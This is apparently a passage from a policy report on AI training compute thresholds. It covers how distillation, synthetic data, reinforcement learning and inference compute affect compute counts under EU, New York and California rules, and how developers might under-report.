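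Maverick's own training therefore used less than a quarter of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, while Behemoth's would have used about five times the threshold. If Behemoth finished training and separately processed all of Maverick's text, the whole project used about 30 times as much compute as Maverick's training alone. The true ratio is probably lower because Meta trained the models alongside each other, a method it calls codistillation. Behemoth produced its probabilities for most of the text during its own training, so Meta had to run it separately only for new data.

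Maverick did far better than its own compute would have predicted from older models. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives one comparison, using Meta's published scores and compute estimated from active parameters and tokens:

| Model | Own training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 68% |
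| Llama 4 Maverick | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | About 5.2 × 10^25 | 74% |

Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B by about 20 points with a seventeenth of the compute. Most of that advantage probably came from improvements that other developers had also made by 2025, such as mixture-of-experts designs and better data, rather than from Behemoth. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost as well as Maverick with only about 1.5 times its compute, and it had no giant teacher during pre-training, although DeepSeek did use reasoning examples from another of its own models in post-training. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but did not publish results for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, which would be the proper comparison.

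Benchmark scores may also overstate Maverick's capability. Meta advertised a high rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but noted that the rating came from an experimental chat version. R&D World, citing TechCrunch, reported that Meta appeared to have tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public.

### A small model with a disclosed teacher

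Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compares distillation with reinforcement learning, the kind of comparison that Meta left out. Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba then trained it on text from larger Qwen3 models and tried two ways of improving it further. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from whether it got them right. The other was a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have assigned at each step.

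The researchers tested the results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high school students:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Additional chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on teachers' text | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Then further distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

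The distilled version did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning, using a tenth of the additional chip time. This tenfold saving comes from a direct comparison on a modern model, but it applies to only a small part of the total compute. Even if each chip achieved 400 trillion operations per second, reinforcement learning would have added less than 2% to the model's pre-training compute, and distillation less than 0.2%. Choosing distillation therefore improved the model's capability while barely changing its counted compute.

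Llama 3.1 405B scored about 23% on the 2024 exam, though it was trained with roughly 20 times as much compute as Qwen3-8B. A regulator who predicted the models' mathematical ability from their training compute would have been badly wrong. But the final round of distillation explains only a small part of Qwen3-8B's lead, because the version that finished with reinforcement learning also scored far above Llama. Both versions had learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which also takes more inference compute.

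Counting the teachers' training compute would not necessarily bring such a model over the EU's threshold. Qwen3-32B, which used more training compute than the other possible teacher, took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. Together, it and its student used about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Do distilled models hold up on new tasks?

If a student model does well only on problems like those its teacher demonstrated, its benchmark scores will exaggerate how far distillation has separated capability from compute. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports this pattern in models with up to 13 billion parameters that were trained on ChatGPT's answers. These students picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but more careful tests found little improvement on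 tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

Later students have done better, partly because their developers started with stronger models and trained them on long worked solutions instead of short answers. DeepSeek released students of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, a few weeks before the 2025 AIME, so the exam's questions could not have been in their training data. Microsoft's report on its Phi-4-reasoning model gives scores for R1 and the largest of these students, a 70-billion-parameter model. The student's score fell from 69.3% on the 2024 exam to 51.5% on the 2025 exam. R1's score also fell, from 78.7% to 70.4%, so some of the decline may be because the new exam was harder, but the student lost about twice as many points as R1.

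The student still solved half of a set of very difficult new problems, far more than most models could have a year earlier. Thirty questions from one mathematics contest are also a narrow test. Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, improved on scheduling and route-planning problems that its training had not targeted. Distilled reasoning seems to transfer to new tasks, though less completely than familiar benchmarks suggest. Factual knowledge probably transfers less well, because a smaller student has less room to store it and a few billion tokens of worked solutions contain little of it. This matters to regulators because the dangerous capabilities that thresholds are meant to catch may depend on both reasoning and factual knowledge.

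### Learning from a competitor's model

A developer can use another company's model as the teacher. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distill American models.

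DeepSeek had responded to a similar accusation in 2025, in material published with its R1 article in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on text from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained a lot of it. This claim is hard to disprove because AI-written answers were widespread on the web by then.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see who queries their models, which makes their accounts better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers. But they compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. More importantly, the number of exchanges measures only how much text a company collected. Measuring how much that text improved its models would require training the same model with and without it.

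Extraction on this scale takes little compute. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each and the teacher used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating the text would have taken about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. (The token average and parameter count are assumptions, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's size.) Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on all of the text would take about as much again, so counting both toward the threshold would make little difference. Nearly all of the compute that made the text valuable went into training the teacher, and the student's developer may not know how much that was.

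### How laws treat the teacher

The European Commission changed its position on distillation during 2025, or at least made it explicit. In April, its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed counting activities that feed directly into a model's training, including the generation of synthetic data, but did not mention distillation teachers. Under the final guidelines, published in July, developers need not count the training compute of a "parent" model used in distillation.

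If a student model trains on teacher-generated text that is not public, the European Commission expects the student's developer to count the compute used to generate that text, including any text the developer discarded. The Commission's guidelines do not explicitly require this when the teacher supplies only probabilities, although their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

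This could decide whether a model like Maverick exceeds the threshold. Maverick's own training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's training text would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10^25. With codistillation, most of the compute used to run Behemoth on that text was also part of Behemoth's training, so Meta could argue that the exemption for parent models covers it.

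The guidelines are confusing enough that lawyers disagree about them. The law firm DLA Piper told clients that the compute count for a distilled model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original, which contradicts the explicit exemption. The firm may have had in mind a passage in which the Commission interprets "model" broadly, so that anything a developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. The passage lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

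New York came closest to regulating student models based on their teachers' training compute. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models distilled from them. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute. The act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities." It would have covered a student trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

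The clause did not cover every distilled model. A student noticeably weaker than its teacher might not have counted as similar, even if it was stronger than most models above the threshold. Training on extracted text can cost much less than the clause's $5 million minimum. Maverick would not have been covered either, because its teacher, Behemoth, was below 10^26. Maverick's chip time would also have cost about $4.3 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, just under the minimum.

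New York removed the distillation clause before it could take effect. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the definition with one taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York seems to have dropped the clause more because it was copying California than because it judged distilled models to be safe.

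| Rule | Training the teacher | Running the teacher | Training the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (July 2025) | Not counted | Counted if it generates non-public text; unclear for probabilities | Counted |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | A teacher above 10^26 could bring its student under the law | Possibly part of the $5 million minimum | Counted |
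| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Same as California |

The final New York text, published by the New York State Senate, counts a model's original training compute when a developer modifies that model. A company that fine-tunes an existing model must therefore include that model's training compute in its total, but a company that trains a new model on the existing model's outputs does not have to, even if the resulting models are equally capable.

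Developers could exploit this difference. Pistillo and Villalobos described how a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below it. They proposed either covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

### Commercial and legal reasons to distill

Three months after Pistillo and Villalobos described that scenario, Meta announced a teacher model, Behemoth, that was above the EU's threshold, and released only its students, which were below it. But the details don't suggest that Meta was trying to avoid the threshold. It publicized Behemoth, boasted about its scores and said it was withholding the model because training had not finished. Lockwood, in *llama 4*, writes that Meta eventually abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. Meta also could have used four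 times as much compute to train Maverick, one of the students, and still stayed below 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold probably did not determine Maverick's size.

The commercial reason for distilling Maverick is much clearer, since it costs less than Behemoth to serve to users. Behemoth performs about 17 times as many operations per generated token, and Maverick fits on a single server with eight H100s. Researchers were also distilling language models years before the first compute threshold, producing DistilBERT and TinyBERT in 2019.

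Another commercial reason to distill a competitor's model is to avoid the cost of developing the same abilities independently. American export rules strengthen that reason for Chinese companies, but those companies are responding to chip controls, not compute thresholds.

A legal motive would be easier to recognize if a developer trained a large teacher and used it only to distill one student. Busbridge and colleagues' results imply that this wastes compute, since ordinary training would produce a better student for the same total. A developer that planned this from the start would need some other reason, such as a rule that ignores the teacher's compute. There is no known case of a developer doing this.

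## What counts as training compute, and how much does the answer matter?

When adding up a model's training compute, a developer might or might not include the compute used for a teacher model, for generating training text with AI models, for failed runs, or for training the models that grade the main model's answers. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is an exact number, but two competent engineers could put the same model on different sides of it by measuring differently or including different items. Companies track money under common accounting principles, but CSET points out that compute has no generally accepted equivalent.

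### Two ways to measure a run

A developer can estimate training compute from its chip use (a hardware estimate) or from the formula of six operations per parameter for each training token (a model estimate). The hardware estimate is only as accurate as the developer's figure for utilization, the share of peak speed that its chips achieved.

The model estimate has smaller errors for conventional designs. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) include this work in a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and get 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the formula gives. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

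The two methods also count different work. Hardware records include everything that ran on the chips, whether or not a rule counts it. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If a developer did this for the whole model, its chips would perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and a hardware estimate that included all of them would be a third higher. But hardware records miss work done on another company's chips, such as running a rival's model to generate text that the developer buys.

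The JRC study compares the two methods using 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference would not be unusual. These developers were relatively open, and the gap could be wider for companies that disclose less.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad estimate, but it doesn't show which estimate was bad.

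The study's annex, meant as model guidance for developers, specifies the harmonic mean instead. This is probably a slip. The harmonic mean is only slightly lower, but the difference can decide whether the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24.

Very low-precision training creates a bigger problem. The European Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, regardless of precision, and the JRC study's annex contains the same rule. But elsewhere the study suggests that for BitNet, a design that stores parameters as single bits, the six in the formula could fall to 0.16. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then count as less than 3 × 10^24. That figure is based on the energy the operations use rather than their number. BitNet replaces multiplications with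 additions, which would reduce the number of operations by about half at most.

### Text written by other models

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated, and making it can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI and its coauthors from Google DeepMind report that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. They describe phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the compute used for synthetic data would bring the total to about a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

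The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, include synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute, so the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission also counts the compute spent on rejected samples, because a developer that keeps the best ten of 100 samples had to generate all 100 to find them. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other material on the web. That makes sense for text a developer has collected, but the exemption is not limited to such text, so a developer could apparently remove its own synthetic data from the count by publishing it, if it was willing to share the data with competitors.

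Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that could be used to train other models. They compare it to human writing, whose production nobody counts as training compute. They also think a company that generates its data should not have a higher count than one that buys similar data. The compute behind a single training example can vary widely, since one developer may keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred. For some datasets, the compute is hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed and with unknown compute.

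These are good reasons to expect imprecise measurements, but the compute still matters for capability. A developer who generates a hundred answers to get one good one is using compute to improve its model. Excluding that compute also gives developers a reason to shift resources from training to data generation.

A broader definition of synthetic data would make the total even harder to calculate. Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Epoch AI notes that current rules do not clearly cover the compute used to build such environments.

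### Practice attempts, graders and failed runs

During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, called "rollouts". Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if the developer trains once on every rollout, leaving out generation would lower the compute count for this stage by about a quarter. The reduction would be much larger if the developer discarded most of the rollouts without training on them.

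The choice of what to count makes a large difference for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. The program learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting position took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games were suited to AlphaGo Zero's abilities at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

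Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are harder to classify. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues would also exclude that compute if the reward model was finished before reinforcement learning began, but would count the compute used to run it. If the reward model and the main model learned from each other, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both. Epoch AI objects to ignoring reward models because the quality of their grades determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

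Almost everyone leaves out failed and discarded runs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute excludes them because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans," such as research that leads to a better training method. (Developers often leave the same runs out of the training costs they publicize.)

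The exclusion makes sense for an experiment from which engineers learned what not to do. It is harder to justify when a developer trains several complete versions of a model and releases the best. The compute used for the rejected versions helped to produce a better model, much as the compute used for 90 rejected text samples did, but the Commission expressly counts only the compute for the samples. A developer could argue that it only learned which version to release from training the others, so the exclusion applies.

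### Models made from other models

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several trained models to combine their strengths. If the models all started from the same original model, adding up their total training compute would count the original model's training several times. Erben and colleagues would count that training once and then add the compute used to specialize each model. The Commission includes the compute that went into all the combined parameters, which should give the same result if the developer doesn't count shared training twice.

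The rules give different totals when a developer combines separate models into a mixture of experts. If it combines ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the total under the Commission's guidelines is 10^26, ten times the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, so their total would be 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. They argue that the mixture mostly reuses abilities its parts already had, but they recognize that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. They know of no evidence that this is happening and would reconsider the rule if it happened.

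The Frontier Model Forum treats models that a developer combines and then trains together as one model, and counts all the compute used to train them. If the developer only links the models, as when a chat model works with a separate safety filter, each remains a separate model with its own total.

Fine-tuning and expansion are simpler in principle. A developer that enlarges a model or trains it further adds the new compute to the original total. If it freezes some of the old parameters, these take about four operations per token instead of six, because it doesn't have to calculate how to change them. But a company modifying somebody else's model may not know the original total. Developers also produce many variants of each model, and the Forum wants them to report only the best one every six months.

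### Four sets of rules

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Epoch AI, for its own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted, including rejected samples | Not counted if reusable for other models | Not counted |
| Public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not counted, unless it learns together with the main model | Not counted |
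| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Not mentioned | Counted under the general rule | Counted | Not specified |
| Discarded runs | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not specified |
| Merged models | All counted if trained together afterward | All counted | Shared training counted once; only the largest part of some mixtures | Not specified |
| Further training of an existing model | Only the best variant reported every six months | Added to the original total | Added to the original total | Counted as post-training |
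| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Items totaling less than 20% need no detailed tracking | None stated |

The differences follow from what each organization wants the number to represent. The Commission starts from the model's capabilities, so it generally counts all compute that contributed to them, with listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues start from the model's parameters, so they count a computation if it changes the parameters directly or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Forum's members have to produce the figures, and its brief is mostly about keeping the calculation consistent and manageable. Epoch AI needs figures it can estimate from outside for hundreds of models, so it counts only pre-training and post-training compute.

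The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute for the same model. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP and is probably general-purpose, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, the developer uses the broader cumulative definition.

Exceptions also make training compute harder to measure. Hardware records cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip, so to exclude one, a developer has to use separate chips or calculate compute from the model. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates for regulation, partly because these reveal fewer trade secrets. They also advise against exempting particular techniques, although their own proposal includes exemptions.

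### One model with several totals

Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 1.5 × 10^24 to post-train it, 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 on discarded runs. The model also learned from a teacher model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| What the rule includes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
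| The above and synthetic data | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The above and discarded runs | 1.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The above and the teacher's training | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |

Epoch AI's method gives the lowest total, as does the JRC study's if the synthetic data could be used to train other models. The Commission's guidelines give 1.15 × 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. None of the four sets of rules requires the larger totals, although a law that counted all the compute used to develop a model would.

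Small details of a rule can matter as much as the main categories. Suppose the developer kept a tenth of the synthetic text it generated. The Commission requires it to count the rejected samples too. If the Commission counted only the text used in training, the synthetic data would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24, and the total would be 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The method of measurement can do the same even when the developer and the regulator agree on what to include. Suppose they count only pre-training and post-training, and the model-based estimate is 9.5 × 10^24. If the hardware estimate is 1.4 times higher, it is 1.33 × 10^25, and the geometric mean of the two is 1.12 × 10^25. If the hardware estimate is lower by the same factor, the mean is 8 × 10^24.

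For most models, neither problem would change the legal outcome. If the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, they fall on different sides of 10^25 only when the lower one is above about 7.1 × 10^24. Models at 10^24 or 10^26 are too far from the threshold to be affected. But developers whose models fall within this narrow range also have the most to gain from a slightly smaller training run. Instead of shrinking the run, they could use a counting method that gives a lower total, which would not make the model any worse.

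Which total is used also affects research on whether compute still predicts capability. Every row of the table describes the same model, but the highest total is about 5.5 times the lowest. A researcher using the lowest would conclude that the developer had become much more efficient. If developers across the industry move compute from pre-training into data generation and teacher models, the link between counted compute and capability will appear to weaken, even if the link between all compute and capability has not changed.

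### How much error a rule allows

The tolerances in the rules make the threshold less exact. Erben and colleagues would let developers omit minor items from detailed tracking if they together make up less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. They point out that thresholds are usually set a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size rarely matters.

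If slightly under 20% of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run consists of minor items, the developer can omit almost 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and report about 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Any run up to nearly 1.25 × 10^25 could drop below the threshold if enough of its compute is in minor items. In the invented model, post-training is only 16% of the lowest total, so on a generous reading the developer could leave post-training out and report 8 × 10^24.

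The study's other proposal partly corrects this. If the omitted work ran on the same chips as the rest, the hardware estimate would still be 1.2 × 10^25. The geometric mean of that figure and the reduced estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 is 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The correction fails if the developer ran the omitted work on separate chips and also left those chips out of its hardware records.

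A small amount of compute can also have a noticeable effect. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for the original model. This raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would therefore let regulators require any item to be counted, however small.

The European Commission's 30% margin in principle allows even more room. If a developer reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure can be as high as 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within 30% of the report. The Commission introduced the margin because developers often have to estimate compute before training ends. It expects their best judgment and a record of their assumptions, so a developer may not simply choose the bottom of the range. But an official would find it hard to prove that an estimate within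 the margin was deliberately low.

### Microsoft's case for leaving out synthetic data

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the industry submission that asked for a tenfold higher threshold, also asked the Commission to leave synthetic data out of the compute count. The submission does not name its sender, but its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists it under Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland. The subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025, a week before the Commission presented a version of its guidelines to the EU's member states.

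Microsoft gave two practical reasons. Developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training. Microsoft also called it "technically infeasible" to work out how much compute went into the parts they do use.

The Commission's final rule avoids much of this difficulty by counting everything generated, so a developer doesn't have to trace which samples it kept. A developer that runs its own generator can estimate the compute from the generator's size and the number of tokens it produced. Epoch AI and its coauthors estimated the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's own phi-4, which suggests that a rough estimate is possible. Microsoft's objection is stronger for data that a developer buys from a supplier who won't disclose the generator's size. It also applies to a library of synthetic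 text used for several models, since each model's total would include the compute used to generate the whole library.

Microsoft develops models that rely on synthetic data, so it had a commercial interest in a lower count. It still supported training compute as the best available measure for the time being, and wanted capability evaluations to replace it as they improved. It also asked the Commission to accept different estimation methods until there was an international standard. The final guidelines let developers use any method that meets the 30% margin, but they keep private synthetic data in the count.

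Other companies objected to the use of compute itself. BSA (2025), a software trade association, warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could identify the wrong companies.

### Ambiguity, advantage and dishonesty

Three developers could each report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model. One bought its synthetic data and left out the compute used to generate it because it could not find out how much that was. Another published its data so that the compute used to generate it would no longer count. The third, the only one to lie, kept its data private but told the Commission that it was public.

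Plenty of evidence suggests that people can disagree in good faith about how to count training compute. Experts with no stake in any model disagree about how to treat synthetic data and mixtures of experts, and the two standard methods often give different totals for the same training run. Even the JRC study, which was meant to clarify the count, specifies two different averages.

There is less evidence that developers interpret the rules in their own favor. Microsoft openly sought a rule that would have reduced the count, which is ordinary lobbying. No developer is known to have interpreted the existing rules in a particular way to stay under a threshold. But outsiders would find this hard to detect, because developers seldom publish their training compute and, according to Erben and colleagues, often don't explain how they calculated it when they do.

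No developer is known to have given a regulator a false compute figure to avoid a threshold, but Erben and colleagues think regulators should prepare for underreporting. Their main check is to compare a developer's two estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of noncompliance. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer that used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24 without the gap standing out. It could also falsify both estimates so that they agreed. Detecting that would require records the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's bills, or an employee willing to report it.

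## Would the link between compute and capability have weakened without regulation?

Developers also have reasons unrelated to the law to get more capability from less training compute. The Lucas critique applies only to the part of the change in the link between compute and capability that a policy caused.

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without compute thresholds. But much of the weakening of the link happened before the thresholds applied, or among models far too small to be affected by them.

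### Reasoning training

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It had trained o1 to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI and its coauthors from Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, with o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%.

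They guess that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the figure, and they are not certain that it built o1 from GPT-4o. The comparison also combines two changes, since o1-high was trained differently and spent much longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar gain. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

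Those proportions no longer hold. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small beside pre-training. But Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer that started with a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and kept up those rates, would use equal amounts for both within about four to seven months. After that, the supply of chips would force reinforcement learning to grow more slowly.

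*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that by January 2026 major gains in capability were coming from additional reinforcement learning. The clearest figure for how developers now divide their compute comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026). Digital Applied concludes that the leading AI companies now also use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. This is plausible, but none of them is known to have published its split for 2026.

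Reports about spending can also overstate reinforcement learning's share of training compute, because chips are less efficient at it than at pre-training. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that divided its chip time equally would perform twice as many operations in pre-training as in reinforcement learning.

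Reinforcement learning loosened the link between compute and capability, even though the EU and California both count the compute it uses, because a small amount improved models so much. As developers use more of it, their compute totals rise. Suppose a developer pre-trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute, the total would be 6.6 × 10^24, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If it used as much as pre-training, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

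### Can inference compute replace training compute?

Reasoning training helps largely because it lets a model make good use of longer answers. Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale?* that models improve much less when answer length is fixed. In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that extra inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. But it argues that reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference, including many set by the evaluation group METR.

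No rule counts the compute that users spend on a finished model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argued in 2025 that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offered a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times as much inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should therefore perform like one pre-trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That would make it as capable as a model trained with more compute than any of the thresholds, even though its counted compute would be only a tenth of the EU threshold.

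Counting inference compute toward the thresholds would be difficult. Ord points out that current thresholds identify dangerous models, while inference compute depends on what each user does. A user could run a model normally for most tasks and use 100,000 times as much compute on a few important ones.

During a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument against public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it has a strong interest in whether thresholds work. The paper's conclusions are Ruiloba Portilla's own.

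Ruiloba Portilla grouped results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens and then leveled off, regardless of which half-year the models were released in. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

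Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. (The quoted token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.) Ruiloba Portilla presents this as a reply to Ord, but Ord's rule implies the same ratio, because 1 / 0.7 is about 1.4. They disagree about how far a developer can take this trade-off before more inference stops helping.

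Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the substitution takes. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. Hoffmann's results suggest that a developer with a tenth of the compute should train a model with roughly a third of the parameters. If that model generated 14 times as many tokens as the larger one, it would use only about 4.6 times as much compute.

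Even so, replacing training compute with inference soon uses more compute than it saves if the product is popular. Suppose a developer replaces a 100-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP with a 32-billion-parameter model trained with 10^24. It saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training. If the larger model would have generated a trillion tokens a day, the smaller one must generate about 14 trillion to do the same work, and the extra inference uses up the saving in about two weeks. This makes inference an expensive way for a company to avoid a threshold. But a group that wanted only a few dangerous answers would never use up the saving, so inference could still undermine the threshold's purpose.

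The benefit of additional inference compute varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released on the same day and differ ninefold in training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests whether models can use tools while helping a customer.

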